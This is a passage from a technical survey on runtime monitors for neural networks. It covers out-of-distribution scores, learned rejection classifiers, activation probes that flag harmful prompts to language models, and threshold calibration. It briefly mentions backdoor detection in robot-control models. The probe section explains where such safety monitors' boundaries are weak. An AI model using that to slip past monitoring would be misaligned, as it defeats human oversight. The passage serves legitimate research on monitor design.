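CTM is the largest cosine between $h$ and any class's weight vector, so its accepted region is a set of cones. NNGuide multiplies the energy by a measure of similarity to nearby training vectors. pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if the last layer were trained on the new image. The 22 scores did not include plain nearest-neighbour distance.

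None of the distance scores beat the softmax scores at catching the network's own errors on either architecture. The distance scores were useful for OOD inputs, mostly those further from the training data.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference between architectures to neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class means point in the same directions as the classifier's weights. Their measure of this alignment corresponds to an overall cosine between means and weights of 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13, but only 0.37 to 0.57 for the ViTs. When the alignment is close, ID vectors have a CTM score near 1, and a narrow cone around each weight vector is a good accepted region. The weights of a weakly aligned network are a poor guide to where its ID features lie, which may be why scores that fit a subspace to the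 training features do better there.

They also explain why energy falls behind on far OOD images. Energy and the largest logit grow with the length of $h$, so an OOD vector can get a good score just by being long, while CTM depends only on its direction.

The Mahalanobis distance rarely reached the leading group, except with Deep Gamblers, where it and the residual did well on some far OOD sets. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 improved it in 93% of cases on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViTs, but usually not enough to reach the leading group. On ImageNet, the rescaled version was the best of all the scores in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the plain one. Projecting the features onto the main subspace before computing the distance also improved results in 50 of 64 comparisons on VGG-13. The projection removes the directions with little variance, which have the largest weights in $D_y$, so noise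 in those directions had probably been dominating the distance.

If geometry determines which score works best, a designer could measure collapse on the training data and choose a score without any OOD images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on the VGG-13 networks that turns eight such measurements into a shortlist of scores, then applied it to 56 ResNet-18 networks. They measured the performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. Compared with using CTM, the best single choice, the shortlist reduced this gap by 55% on near OOD images, 75% on mid ones and 80% on far ones.

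Much of that gain comes from the length of the shortlist, which contained about eight scores. The test counted only the best of them, which a designer couldn't identify without OOD images. Random shortlists of the same length also reduced the gap, by 30%, 61% and 44%. On ImageNet networks and ViTs, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist. The measurements therefore help designers choose between scores for closely related convolutional networks, but there is no evidence yet that they help with other networks.

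### Adding two distances together

COMBOOD, which first appeared at a 2024 conference, adds a nearest-neighbour score to a Mahalanobis score. With $n$ features and up to a constant, the sum is

$$S(h) = -\sqrt{n}\,\ln r_k - \tfrac12 D^2$$

and the monitor accepts high values. The second term is the logarithm of a Gaussian density. The first resembles the logarithm of the nearest-neighbour density estimate, but with $\sqrt{n}$ in place of $n$. With 512 features, doubling $r_k$ lowers the score by 15.7, as much as increasing $D^2$ by 31.4. As $r_k$ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, so the monitor accepts a vector close enough to a stored one whatever its Mahalanobis distance.

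The nearest-neighbour distance uses features from the last hidden layer, rescaled to length 1, while the Mahalanobis distance uses the smallest and largest value entering each activation layer. A network with $r$ such layers therefore gives only $2r$ values. Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that these extreme values restore information about magnitude that the rescaling removes. They fit one Gaussian to all classes together, which gives a single ellipsoid.

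They tested ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives the same ranking probability as before.

| ID data | OOD sets | Mahalanobis on extremes | Nearest neighbours | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 70.8 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| ImageNet | Near | 62.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.5 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
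| ImageNet | Far | 88.2 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

The gains on near images are small, and on CIFAR-100 the combination is worse than nearest neighbours alone. The ImageNet "near" group is also easier than its name suggests, because it includes iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which Yang and colleagues count as far. On CIFAR-100, the gain on far images comes mainly from SVHN and textures. On SVHN, the ellipsoid alone reaches 98.8, compared with 84.2 for nearest neighbours.

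COMBOOD took 5.4 milliseconds per image on ImageNet. That figure assumes that the two distances run in parallel and counts only the slower one.

### Confidence plus the direction of the residual

CORE splits $h$ into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{h\cdot w_{\hat y}}{\|w_{\hat y}\|^2}\,w_{\hat y}, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

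Unlike the PCA residual, which leaves out the main directions of the data, this remainder leaves out a single direction determined by the classifier. For each class $y$, Yang and colleagues average the remainders of the training images and keep only the direction of that average, $v_y$. For a new image, they compute the cosine between its remainder $h_\perp$ and $v_{\hat y}$, the direction for the predicted class. They then express this cosine and the energy as standard deviations from their ID means and add the two.

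Suppose $w_{\hat y}$ points along the first axis and $v_{\hat y}$ along the second. The vectors (3, 1, 1) and (3, −1, 1) have the same logit for the predicted class, but the cosines between their remainders and $v_{\hat y}$ are 0.71 and −0.71. A threshold on the cosine alone accepts a cone of remainders around $v_{\hat y}$.

Yang and colleagues argue that the two signals fail almost independently because they come from directions at right angles. The geometry doesn't imply this, because energy uses the logits of all classes, and the other classes' weights can overlap with $h_\perp$. Their measurements partly support the claim. On ID images, the correlation between the two signals was at most 0.08 for three networks, but 0.32 and 0.49 for the other two.

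They also describe the sum as an "OR" that rejects an input if either signal is abnormal. But a cosine can't go below −1, and energy has no upper limit. Doubling $h$ leaves the cosine unchanged and usually raises the energy, so a long enough vector in the right direction is accepted whatever its cosine.

CORE needs 8 MB for the class directions and less than 0.001 milliseconds per image. In the main comparison of 17 scores on five networks, it had the highest average ranking probability (84.9%), followed by Mahalanobis on vectors of length 1 (83.6%). COMBOOD reached 80.5% and nearest neighbours 72.7%. But the methods that need training data used all of it on CIFAR-100 and only 1% of it on ImageNet. The next table combines their CIFAR-100 results with their ImageNet results for the whole training set.

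| Network and ID data | Energy | Mahalanobis, length 1 | Nearest neighbours | ViM | COMBOOD | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 80.3 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 83.9 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.4 | 87.5 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3 | 84.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 85.1 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 90.2 | 85.9 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
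| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

With all the data, COMBOOD's average is slightly higher than CORE's. CORE still leads on all three ImageNet networks, and its results barely change with the amount of data, which matters if training images or memory are scarce. Nearest neighbours are much more sensitive to the amount of data. On ViT-B they reached 77.8% with all of it but fell below chance with less, to 37.0% with a tenth and 44.8% with a hundredth.

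Rajasekaran et al. and Yang et al. used only OOD labels, so neither tested how well their scores catch the network's errors on ID images.

Splitting the OOD sets into near and far shows where CORE improves on energy alone. The near and far figures are averages of those that Yang and colleagues give for each set, on ImageNet with 1% of the training data.

| Network and ID data | Near, energy | Near, CORE | Far, energy | Far, CORE |
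|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 81.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.9 | 81.0 | 86.3 | 90.1 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 76.1 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 82.1 | 88.9 | 85.2 | 91.9 |

CORE's gains on far sets hold for every network, but its gains on near sets hold only on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the near-set gains come almost entirely from ImageNet-O, where the ranking probability rises from 75.0% to 92.9%. On SSB-hard, the hardest near set for all three ImageNet networks, CORE does worse than energy with ResNet-50 (67.6% against 70.3%) and ViT-B (70.1% against 71.5%), but better with Swin-B (83.1% against 79.1%).

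## Learning the boundary from examples of what to reject

Designers fit box and distance boundaries to inputs that the monitor should accept. If they also have examples that it should reject, they can train a second classifier to separate the two groups and use that classifier's decision boundary for the monitor.

Suppose the training set has $n_A$ examples to accept, with density $p_A$, and $n_R$ examples to reject, with density $p_R$. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss estimates the probability $q(x)$ that $x$ belongs to the second group, and a perfect estimate satisfies

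$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} = \frac{n_R}{n_A}\cdot\frac{p_R(x)}{p_A(x)}$$

A threshold on $q$ is therefore a threshold on the ratio of the two densities. If the first group is ID data and the second is OOD data, this ratio is the likelihood ratio $g$.

Rejected examples limit the accepted region only on the sides where they lie. Suppose a single feature has variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 among the accepted examples and mean 4 among the rejected ones. With equal numbers of each, the monitor accepts everything below 2, including values far below any in the training data. If the designer adds rejected examples around −4, a flexible classifier learns a second cut-off near −2, but a linear classifier can have only one cut-off on a single feature.

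### Where the rejected examples come from

The network's own errors show where it confuses its classes. They have to come from images it was not trained on, because training removes most errors on the training images. As with error boxes, there may be few errors to use, and they all come from familiar kinds of input.

The designer can make any number of altered images by blurring, rotating or brightening each image until the network fails on it. The monitor learns from these how much of each alteration makes the network fail, but only for the alterations the designer included.

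A monitor can learn to reject objects the network has no label for by training on collected outliers, such as house numbers for a network that classifies animals and vehicles. These outliers are often easy to tell from the network's training data, with a wide gap between the two. The boundary can end up almost anywhere in that gap, so the monitor may accept near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data more closely.

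Unlabelled deployment data consists of inputs recorded while the system is running. It includes the OOD inputs that the system receives in practice, but they are mixed with ordinary ones, and nobody has marked which are which. It also covers only the inputs received so far, so it may lack kinds of OOD input that appear later.

The first two sources can be used to train the monitor directly to reject wrong outputs, because the designer knows the right answer for each image. The other two mainly train it to recognize OOD inputs, so it still needs an estimate of risk.

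### What in-distribution data cannot teach

Franc and colleagues prove that ID data alone is not enough to learn the best monitor for a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, unless the designer makes assumptions about the distributions. They use a standard definition of learnability called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A learning algorithm receives $m$ labelled ID examples and returns a classifier and a monitor. For any tolerances $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\delta$, there must be a sample size that guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

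- the weighted risk from accepted errors and accepted OOD inputs is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the lowest possible
- the share of ID inputs accepted is at least $\mathrm{tpr}_{\min} - \varepsilon_2$

The same sample size has to work for every ID distribution and every OOD distribution. By the theorem, no algorithm can meet this requirement if it has at least two different monitors to choose from. Restricting the choice to simple shapes such as boxes therefore doesn't help.

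Suppose, for example, that ID inputs have one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network is equally reliable everywhere. The monitor must accept 90% of ID inputs, so it can reject at most a tenth of the interval. OOD inputs might all fall between 0 and 0.1, or they might all fall between 0.9 and 1. A perfect monitor exists for each case, but the ID data looks the same in both, so collecting more of it doesn't help the algorithm tell them apart. Whatever part of the interval the algorithm rejects, the shares of OOD inputs it misses in the two cases add up to at least 1, so it misses at least half of them in one case.

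Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, analyse a related failure of the confidence threshold. They consider a network that meets a class in operation that was missing from its training data. The following probabilities illustrate it with three known classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Unseen class | Confidence |
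|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Second image | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The network learns only how probability divides among the known classes, so its confidence in the first image is $0.28/0.30$. A monitor meant to catch the unseen class should reject the first image before the second, but a confidence threshold does the opposite. If the known classes are equally likely, the confidence is one third regardless of how likely the unseen class is. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that every confidence threshold makes a different decision from the optimal rule for some class probabilities.

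The theorem of Franc and colleagues rules out a guarantee that covers every possible OOD source, but it doesn't show that a boundary based on a box or a distance will do badly on the inputs a particular system receives. An assumption about those inputs can also make ID data useful for finding the ideal boundary. If OOD inputs are spread evenly, for example, the ideal boundary is a threshold on the density of ID data. The theorem doesn't affect Chow's rule, because that rule ignores OOD inputs.

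The theorem also does not imply that any collection of outliers is enough. In the two-world example, a monitor trained on outliers between 0 and 0.1 would use the whole tenth it is allowed to reject on that interval. If the OOD inputs fell between 0.9 and 1 instead, it would miss all of them.

### POSCOD, step by step

POSCOD, the method that Franc and colleagues propose, gets its information about OOD inputs from unlabelled deployment data. The name stands for "plugin estimate of the optimal SCOD strategy", where SCOD is selective classification with OOD data. The method estimates the two quantities in the optimal score, the conditional risk $r$ and the likelihood ratio $g$:

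1. Train the classifier on $m$ labelled ID images in the ordinary way, and estimate $r$ from its softmax probabilities.
2. Pool the ID images with $n$ unlabelled ones, and mark each image only by its source, I for the ID set or U for the unlabelled set.
3. Train a second classifier, the corrected sigmoid, to predict the source.
4. Recover the share of OOD images in the unlabelled set from one of the fitted parameters.
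5. Compute $g$ and add it to $r$ with the weight from the theorem on the optimal score.
6. Choose the cut-off at which the monitor accepts the required share of ID images.

The third step needs a correction because the unlabelled set also contains ID images. Let $\pi_U = n/(m+n)$ be the share of unlabelled images in the pool, and $\pi_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the share of OOD images among them. The odds that an image came from the unlabelled set are

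$$\frac{p(U \mid x)}{p(I \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_U}{1-\pi_U}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{tr}}\,g(x) + 1 - \pi_{\mathrm{tr}}\right)$$

If the two sets are the same size and half the unlabelled images are OOD, the odds that an image $x$ came from the unlabelled set rather than the ID set are $0.5 + 0.5\,g(x)$. For an image that is certainly ID, $g$ is zero, and the probability that it came from the ID set is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. This is the highest probability a classifier can correctly assign, because such images occur in both sets.

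An ordinary sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{\theta\cdot h})$, has the wrong shape for this because it approaches 1 for images that look clearly ID. Earlier methods used it anyway, including that of Narasimhan and colleagues. The corrected version has an extra parameter $a$:

$$p(I \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + |a| + e^{\theta\cdot h}}$$

(Here $h$ includes a constant feature.) The probability now levels off at $1/(1+|a|)$, and the height of this ceiling reveals the OOD share:

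$$\pi_{\mathrm{tr}} = 1 + |a| - \frac{|a|}{\pi_U}$$

With sets of equal size, $a = 0.5$ gives an OOD share of 50%, and $a = 0.8$ gives 20%. Rearranging the formula for the odds then yields $g$. In the 50% case, an image with a probability of 0.5 of coming from the ID set has $g = 1$, and one with a probability of 0.2 has $g = 7$. (POSCOD leaves out a constant term in $g$, because the cut-off in the last step absorbs it.)

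The corrected sigmoid is exact if the ID and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance, which makes the ideal boundary between them flat. It can also be a good approximation for other features, but the designer has to check this on data. Recovering the OOD share requires an OOD source with no ID data mixed in. If a fifth of the images from that source were ID images, an OOD share of 50% would look like 40%. The share doesn't need to match the share in deployment, because it only sets the scale of $g$.

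### How well POSCOD works

The ImageNet experiments used the same network, OOD sets and risk area as the earlier comparison of the line with SIRC. The table gives risk areas in percent, where lower is better. The best single score is whichever of nine scores, including confidence, did best on the test images. The other columns use the line, and "standard" and "corrected" refer to the sigmoid. Unlabelled sets were half OOD unless the heading gives a different proportion.

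| OOD images | Best single score | Standard | Corrected | Corrected, 20% OOD | Corrected, 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 17.43 | 7.28 | 6.37 | 13.91 | 17.20 |
| NINCO (near) | 13.50 | 8.83 | 7.44 | 12.68 | 12.41 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 6.95 | 5.15 | 4.16 | 4.36 | 4.54 |
| Textures (far) | 7.03 | 5.33 | 4.38 | 4.98 | 5.52 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 8.85 | 7.22 | 6.48 | 7.68 | 9.11 |

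When half of the set is OOD, POSCOD reduces the area by 27% to 63% compared with the best single score and by 10% to 19% compared with the standard sigmoid. It also does better on four of the five sets than the ratio that Franc and colleagues learned from a clean sample of OOD images, so the lack of labels did little harm here.

The correction seems to help mainly by putting $g$ on the right scale. Used alone, the ratio from the corrected sigmoid does slightly worse than the one from the standard sigmoid on all five sets. It does better only when the line adds it to the conditional risk, where the scale determines how much each term counts.

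When only a tenth of the unlabelled images are OOD, most of the gain on near sets disappears, and on OpenImage-O the method does worse than the best single score. This matters because in many systems far fewer than half of the inputs will be OOD. The unlabelled images also came from the same OOD sets as the test images, although no image appeared in both. The results therefore show how well the monitor learns to detect kinds of OOD input that were in its unlabelled data, not how well it detects new kinds.

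On CIFAR-10, Franc and colleagues retrained all the layers of the second classifier instead of just the last, which allows a curved boundary in the original feature space. With house numbers as the OOD set, the area fell to 0.37, compared with 3.14 for the best single score. With CIFAR-100 images, however, POSCOD had an area of 8.93, worse than confidence at 6.70 and nearest neighbours at 5.41. Learning the ratio from clean CIFAR-100 images reduced the area to 3.66, so the second classifier could evidently represent a good boundary, but training on the unlabelled mixture didn't produce one.

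### Learning from the network's high-loss inputs

Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, train a monitor to reject images on which a traffic-sign recognition network is likely to have a high loss. They run the trained network on images held back from its training, compute its loss on each, and label the image "reject" if the loss exceeds a limit $t$. A second network, the monitor, then learns to predict these labels from the images alone.

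The loss is $-\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a prediction is wrong, $p_c$ is below 0.5, so the loss is above 0.693. Some correct predictions also have losses above 0.693, because with 43 classes the correct class can have the highest probability even if that probability is well below 0.5. In theory, a loss limit just under 0.693 marks every error for rejection, along with as few correct outputs as possible.

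The monitor didn't learn to separate the accept and reject groups at $t = 0.6$, so Scholz and colleagues lowered the limit until there were enough examples to reject. For traffic signs they used 0.005, which labels an image "reject" whenever the network gives the correct class less than 99.5% confidence, so most of what this monitor learns to reject are images the network classifies correctly.

They compared it with a confidence threshold on GTSRB and Fashion-MNIST, choosing settings with similar residual hazards. The table gives percentages of all test images.

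| Dataset and monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, loss-based | 7.4 | 2.1 | 37.3 |
| GTSRB, confidence of 0.8 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, loss-based | 9.9 | 2.1 | 27.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, confidence of 0.9 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 19.1 |

On traffic signs, the learned monitor raises about five times as many false alarms as the confidence threshold for almost the same safety gain. It also rejects every image from three of the 43 classes, all rare in the training data.

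Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that confidence offers the better trade-off. They argue for the learned monitor because it catches some errors at every level of confidence, including errors above the threshold, which they regard as the most dangerous. This is an advantage if the system has no other defence against confident errors. But a confidence threshold that rejected as many images as the learned monitor would be much higher than 0.8 and would also catch some of those errors.

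Both networks were small, and the traffic-sign classifier was only 90.5% accurate. All test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show what the monitor would do with fog, graffiti or foreign signs.

### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

*TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* (2024) gives the second classifier more to work with. Its design follows a method for detecting hardware faults, in which engineers run a function, run its inverse on the result, and check that they recover the input. An image classifier has no exact inverse because it discards information, so a generator learns an approximate one. The monitor works in three steps:

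1. The classifier predicts a class, and the monitor condenses its internal activations into a short feature vector.
2. The generator builds an image from the predicted class and the feature vector.
3. A learned monitor examines the original image, the generated image and the feature vector together, and accepts or rejects the output.

The generator trains only on images that the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier labels a house number "truck", the generator should produce an image with the features of a truck, and the mismatch between that image and the original reveals the error.

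The experiments used ResNet classifiers for CIFAR-10. The examples to reject were the classifier's errors, images altered until it failed, images with small perturbations computed to mislead it, and images from five other datasets. On test images, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on inputs to accept and on inputs to reject) was 99.52%. At a setting that accepted 95% of in-scope inputs, it accepted 3.42% of out-of-scope ones.

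The generated image contributed little to this result. Removing the original image lowered accuracy by 25.2 points, while adding both the feature vector and the generated image raised it by only about 4. One reason is that, even for images within the classifier's scope, the classifier recognised only about 92% of the best generator's reconstructions as the right class. Another may be that the original image alone often makes the task easy, since digits and textures look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs.

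The inputs the classifier got wrong remained the hardest to detect. They are the only examples to reject that come unaltered from the classifier's dataset, so the monitor can't reject them just by recognising another dataset or a distortion.

*TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* also tests monitors trained on different combinations of rejected examples against all kinds, to see what each kind contributes. It attributes the high overall accuracy to including the various kinds of failure in the monitor's training. That accuracy therefore applies to new images of the kinds included in training, and a monitor is likely to do worse on a kind that was left out.

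### Flat and curved boundaries in language models

Monitors for language models often use the model's activations to detect harmful requests. The monitor is usually a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and therefore has a flat boundary. With plenty of labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, a designer can easily train a classifier with a curved boundary instead.

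In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared several boundary shapes on the same data. For each prompt, they averaged the activation vectors at one layer over all the tokens (the pieces into which the model splits text) to get a single vector $z$. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, which has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless.

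Their polynomial probe adds higher powers to the linear score:

$$s(z) = w_0 + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\,\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k$$

The second-degree terms let the score depend on products of two activations. If harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a flat boundary classifies at most three of the four points correctly, but the sign of $z_1 z_2$ classifies all four correctly. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add one degree at a time, so stopping after the first degree gives exactly the linear probe.

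They also tested a bilinear probe, which measures the squared length of $z$ after a linear map, and multilayer probes, which are small neural networks about the same size as the polynomial. A cut-off on the bilinear score gives a tube, like the one from the residual score. The table shows F1 in percent for flagging harmful prompts among the test prompts, averaged over five training runs. The last two columns give the polynomial probe's lead over the linear one, on the test prompts and on validation prompts set aside at random from the training set.

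| Language model | Linear | Bilinear | Multilayer | Polynomial | Lead, test | Lead, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 | 2.08 |

Curvature adds between 0.04 and 1.35 F1 points on the test prompts. The three curved probes differ by at most about a point, even though one has a tube-shaped boundary. Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains for some categories of harmful prompt, up to 10% in accuracy over the linear probe on certain models. With only 1,700 test prompts, differences of less than a point may depend on which prompts the test set contains. F1 also doesn't show how many more harmful prompts a curved probe would catch at a fixed false-alarm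 rate.

Every probe scores 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the validation set. The validation prompts are a random sample of the training set and the test prompts come from a separate set, so the drop probably reflects a difference between the two. The drop is several times larger than any gain from curvature. For Qwen3, the gain of 1.85 points on the validation prompts almost vanishes on the test set.

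A high-degree polynomial can also behave erratically far from its training data. Doubling every activation multiplies the fifth-degree terms by 32 but only doubles the weighted sum in a linear probe. All these probes take an average over tokens as input, so the comparison doesn't show how much a monitor would gain from an attention-based probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

Each degree that the polynomial probe adds has 64 times as many parameters as the linear probe. To save computation, Oldfield and colleagues evaluate the higher degrees only when the probability of harm estimated so far lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$, the linear probe alone decides every prompt whose linear score is above 2.2 or below −2.2. The final boundary can therefore curve only inside a slab around the linear probe's flat boundary, and the higher degrees cannot catch a harmful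 prompt that the linear probe confidently accepts. On Gemma 3, this shortcut often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe, so most of the benefit of curvature lay close to the flat boundary.

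## Setting the threshold and the size of the accepted region

A score defines a family of possible regions, and the designer picks one by setting the threshold. Suppose two ID features follow a Gaussian distribution. An ellipse with a maximum Mahalanobis distance of 2 accepts 86% of ID vectors. Raising the maximum to 2.45 accepts 95%, and raising it to 3 accepts 98.9%. All three ellipses have the same centre and proportions, but the largest covers more than twice the area of the smallest, so more wrong outputs could fall inside it.

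In this section, a higher score means a more unusual input, and the monitor rejects inputs that score above the threshold. When a monitor uses confidence, the score is one minus the confidence.

### A quantile of held-out scores

The usual method needs only ID data. The designer computes the score of each input in a held-out set, sorts the scores, and puts the threshold where 95% of them lie below it. The designer must not have used these inputs to train the network or fit the score. For example, in a nearest-neighbour monitor with $k = 1$, each stored training vector is at distance 0 from itself, so a threshold set from the training scores would be 0, and the monitor would reject nearly every new input.

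If the held-out set includes inputs that the network gets wrong, some of the 5% that the monitor rejects are correct rejections. To control false alarms, the designer should set the threshold using only the inputs that the network gets right.

Even a low false-alarm rate per input can produce frequent alarms. At ten frames a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of correct outputs raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. *TMT* (2026), which detects backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in models that control robots, bases one of its two thresholds on whole runs. It takes the highest score in each harmless run of the robot, then sets the threshold at the 99% quantile of these maxima plus their median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical value lies from the median. *TERMon* (2026) checks eight values against learned ranges on every inference, with a budget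 for false alarms, and uses a second rule to combine the flags from successive inferences. This suits persistent faults, but the extra inferences take time.

### Enlarging a box by a margin

The smallest and largest training values determine the size of a box, but the box is often too small because an input has to stay within every limit at once. Henzinger and colleagues therefore enlarged their boxes by 9% or 10%. Such a percentage is hard to interpret. With 40 features, making every side 10% longer multiplies the volume by 45, but few inputs of any kind may fall in the added space.

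The designer can choose the margin from data instead. For each held-out vector, the designer computes the smallest enlargement at which some box of the predicted class would accept it, then sets the margin to the 95% quantile of these values. This is the quantile method with the distance of Lukina and colleagues as the score. BAM, the box monitor for object detectors, sizes its boxes in much the same way.

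A proportional margin fails for a feature that never varied in training. If a ReLU neuron was 0 for every training image of a class, both limits are 0, and enlarging the interval by any percentage leaves them at 0. A fixed margin $\delta$ on every side avoids this, but makes sense only if the features have similar ranges.

### The conformal threshold

The 95% quantile of a sample differs from the 95% quantile of the population behind it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score, corrects for the size of the sample. With $N$ calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

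$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this formula in a safety filter for robots. With 999 calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, $k$ is $0.95 \times 1000 = 950$, so the monitor rejects an input if its score exceeds the 950th smallest. A new score from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the sorted calibration scores. Fifty of those positions lie above the 950th score, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%, or possibly less if some scores are tied.

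The same rule can be written as a p-value, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, do:

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \left|\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}\right|}{N+1}$$

The monitor rejects $x$ if $u(x) \le \alpha$. If 20 of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the score of $x$, $u(x)$ is 0.021, and the monitor rejects $x$ at a 5% target ($\alpha = 0.05$). The smallest possible value of $u(x)$ is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of calibration scores, so a 5% target needs at least 19 scores and a 1% target at least 99.

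The guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this assumption, but it fails when the calibration frames all come from a single sunny drive and the new frame comes from a foggy one.

Even with exchangeable data, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate across these sets. If no scores tie, it is a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $N+1-\ell$, where $\ell = \lfloor (N+1)\alpha \rfloor$. For 999 scores and a 5% target, this is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give an actual rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 scores, the range is roughly 1.7% to 10%.

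Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They split its extra images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they used a 10% target and measured the true rate on the more than 520,000 images outside it. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts.

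A designer with only one calibration set can get more certainty by choosing a higher score as the threshold. If the threshold is the 959th smallest of 999 scores, the average rate is 4.1%, and by the same Beta formula more than 90% of calibration sets keep the true rate at or below 5%. This works for one threshold that the designer fixes in advance. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 scores and 90% certainty, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

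The rejection rate is also an average over different kinds of input. If 90% of the images are from daytime and the monitor rejects 2% of those, it can reject 32% of the night images and still meet an overall target of 5%. Separate thresholds for day and night would fix this, but each needs its own calibration scores.

The guarantee does not cover missed detections. A monitor that scores inputs at random meets the 5% false-alarm target but accepts 95% of the network's errors. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often reduces a monitor's power to detect what it is meant to detect.

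### Searching for a threshold on labelled data

If the designer knows which outputs in the tuning set were wrong, a search can account for both wrong outputs accepted and correct outputs rejected. It sorts the scores, computes a performance measure at every possible threshold, and keeps the threshold that performs best. The chosen threshold depends heavily on the measure.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, began with F1, treating a correct rejection as the success to count. (Li and colleagues, in their test of two thresholds, counted correct acceptances instead.) In terms of the monitor's outcomes,

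$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{correct rejections}}{2 \cdot \text{correct rejections} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed detections}}$$

In 116 of the paper's 864 experiments, the threshold with the best F1 on the tuning set made the monitor reject every sample in the evaluation set. The paper attributes this to tuning sets with very unequal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

Take a tuning set with 800 wrong outputs and 200 correct ones. A selective monitor catches 80% of the wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the correct ones, which is respectable. Rejecting everything still has a higher F1:

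| Tuning set | Monitor | F1 | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 wrong, 200 correct | Rejects everything | 0.889 | 0 |
| 800 wrong, 200 correct | Selective | 0.877 | 0.849 |
| 800 wrong, 200 correct repeated four times | Rejects everything | 0.667 | 0 |
| 800 wrong, 200 correct repeated four times | Selective | 0.842 | 0.849 |

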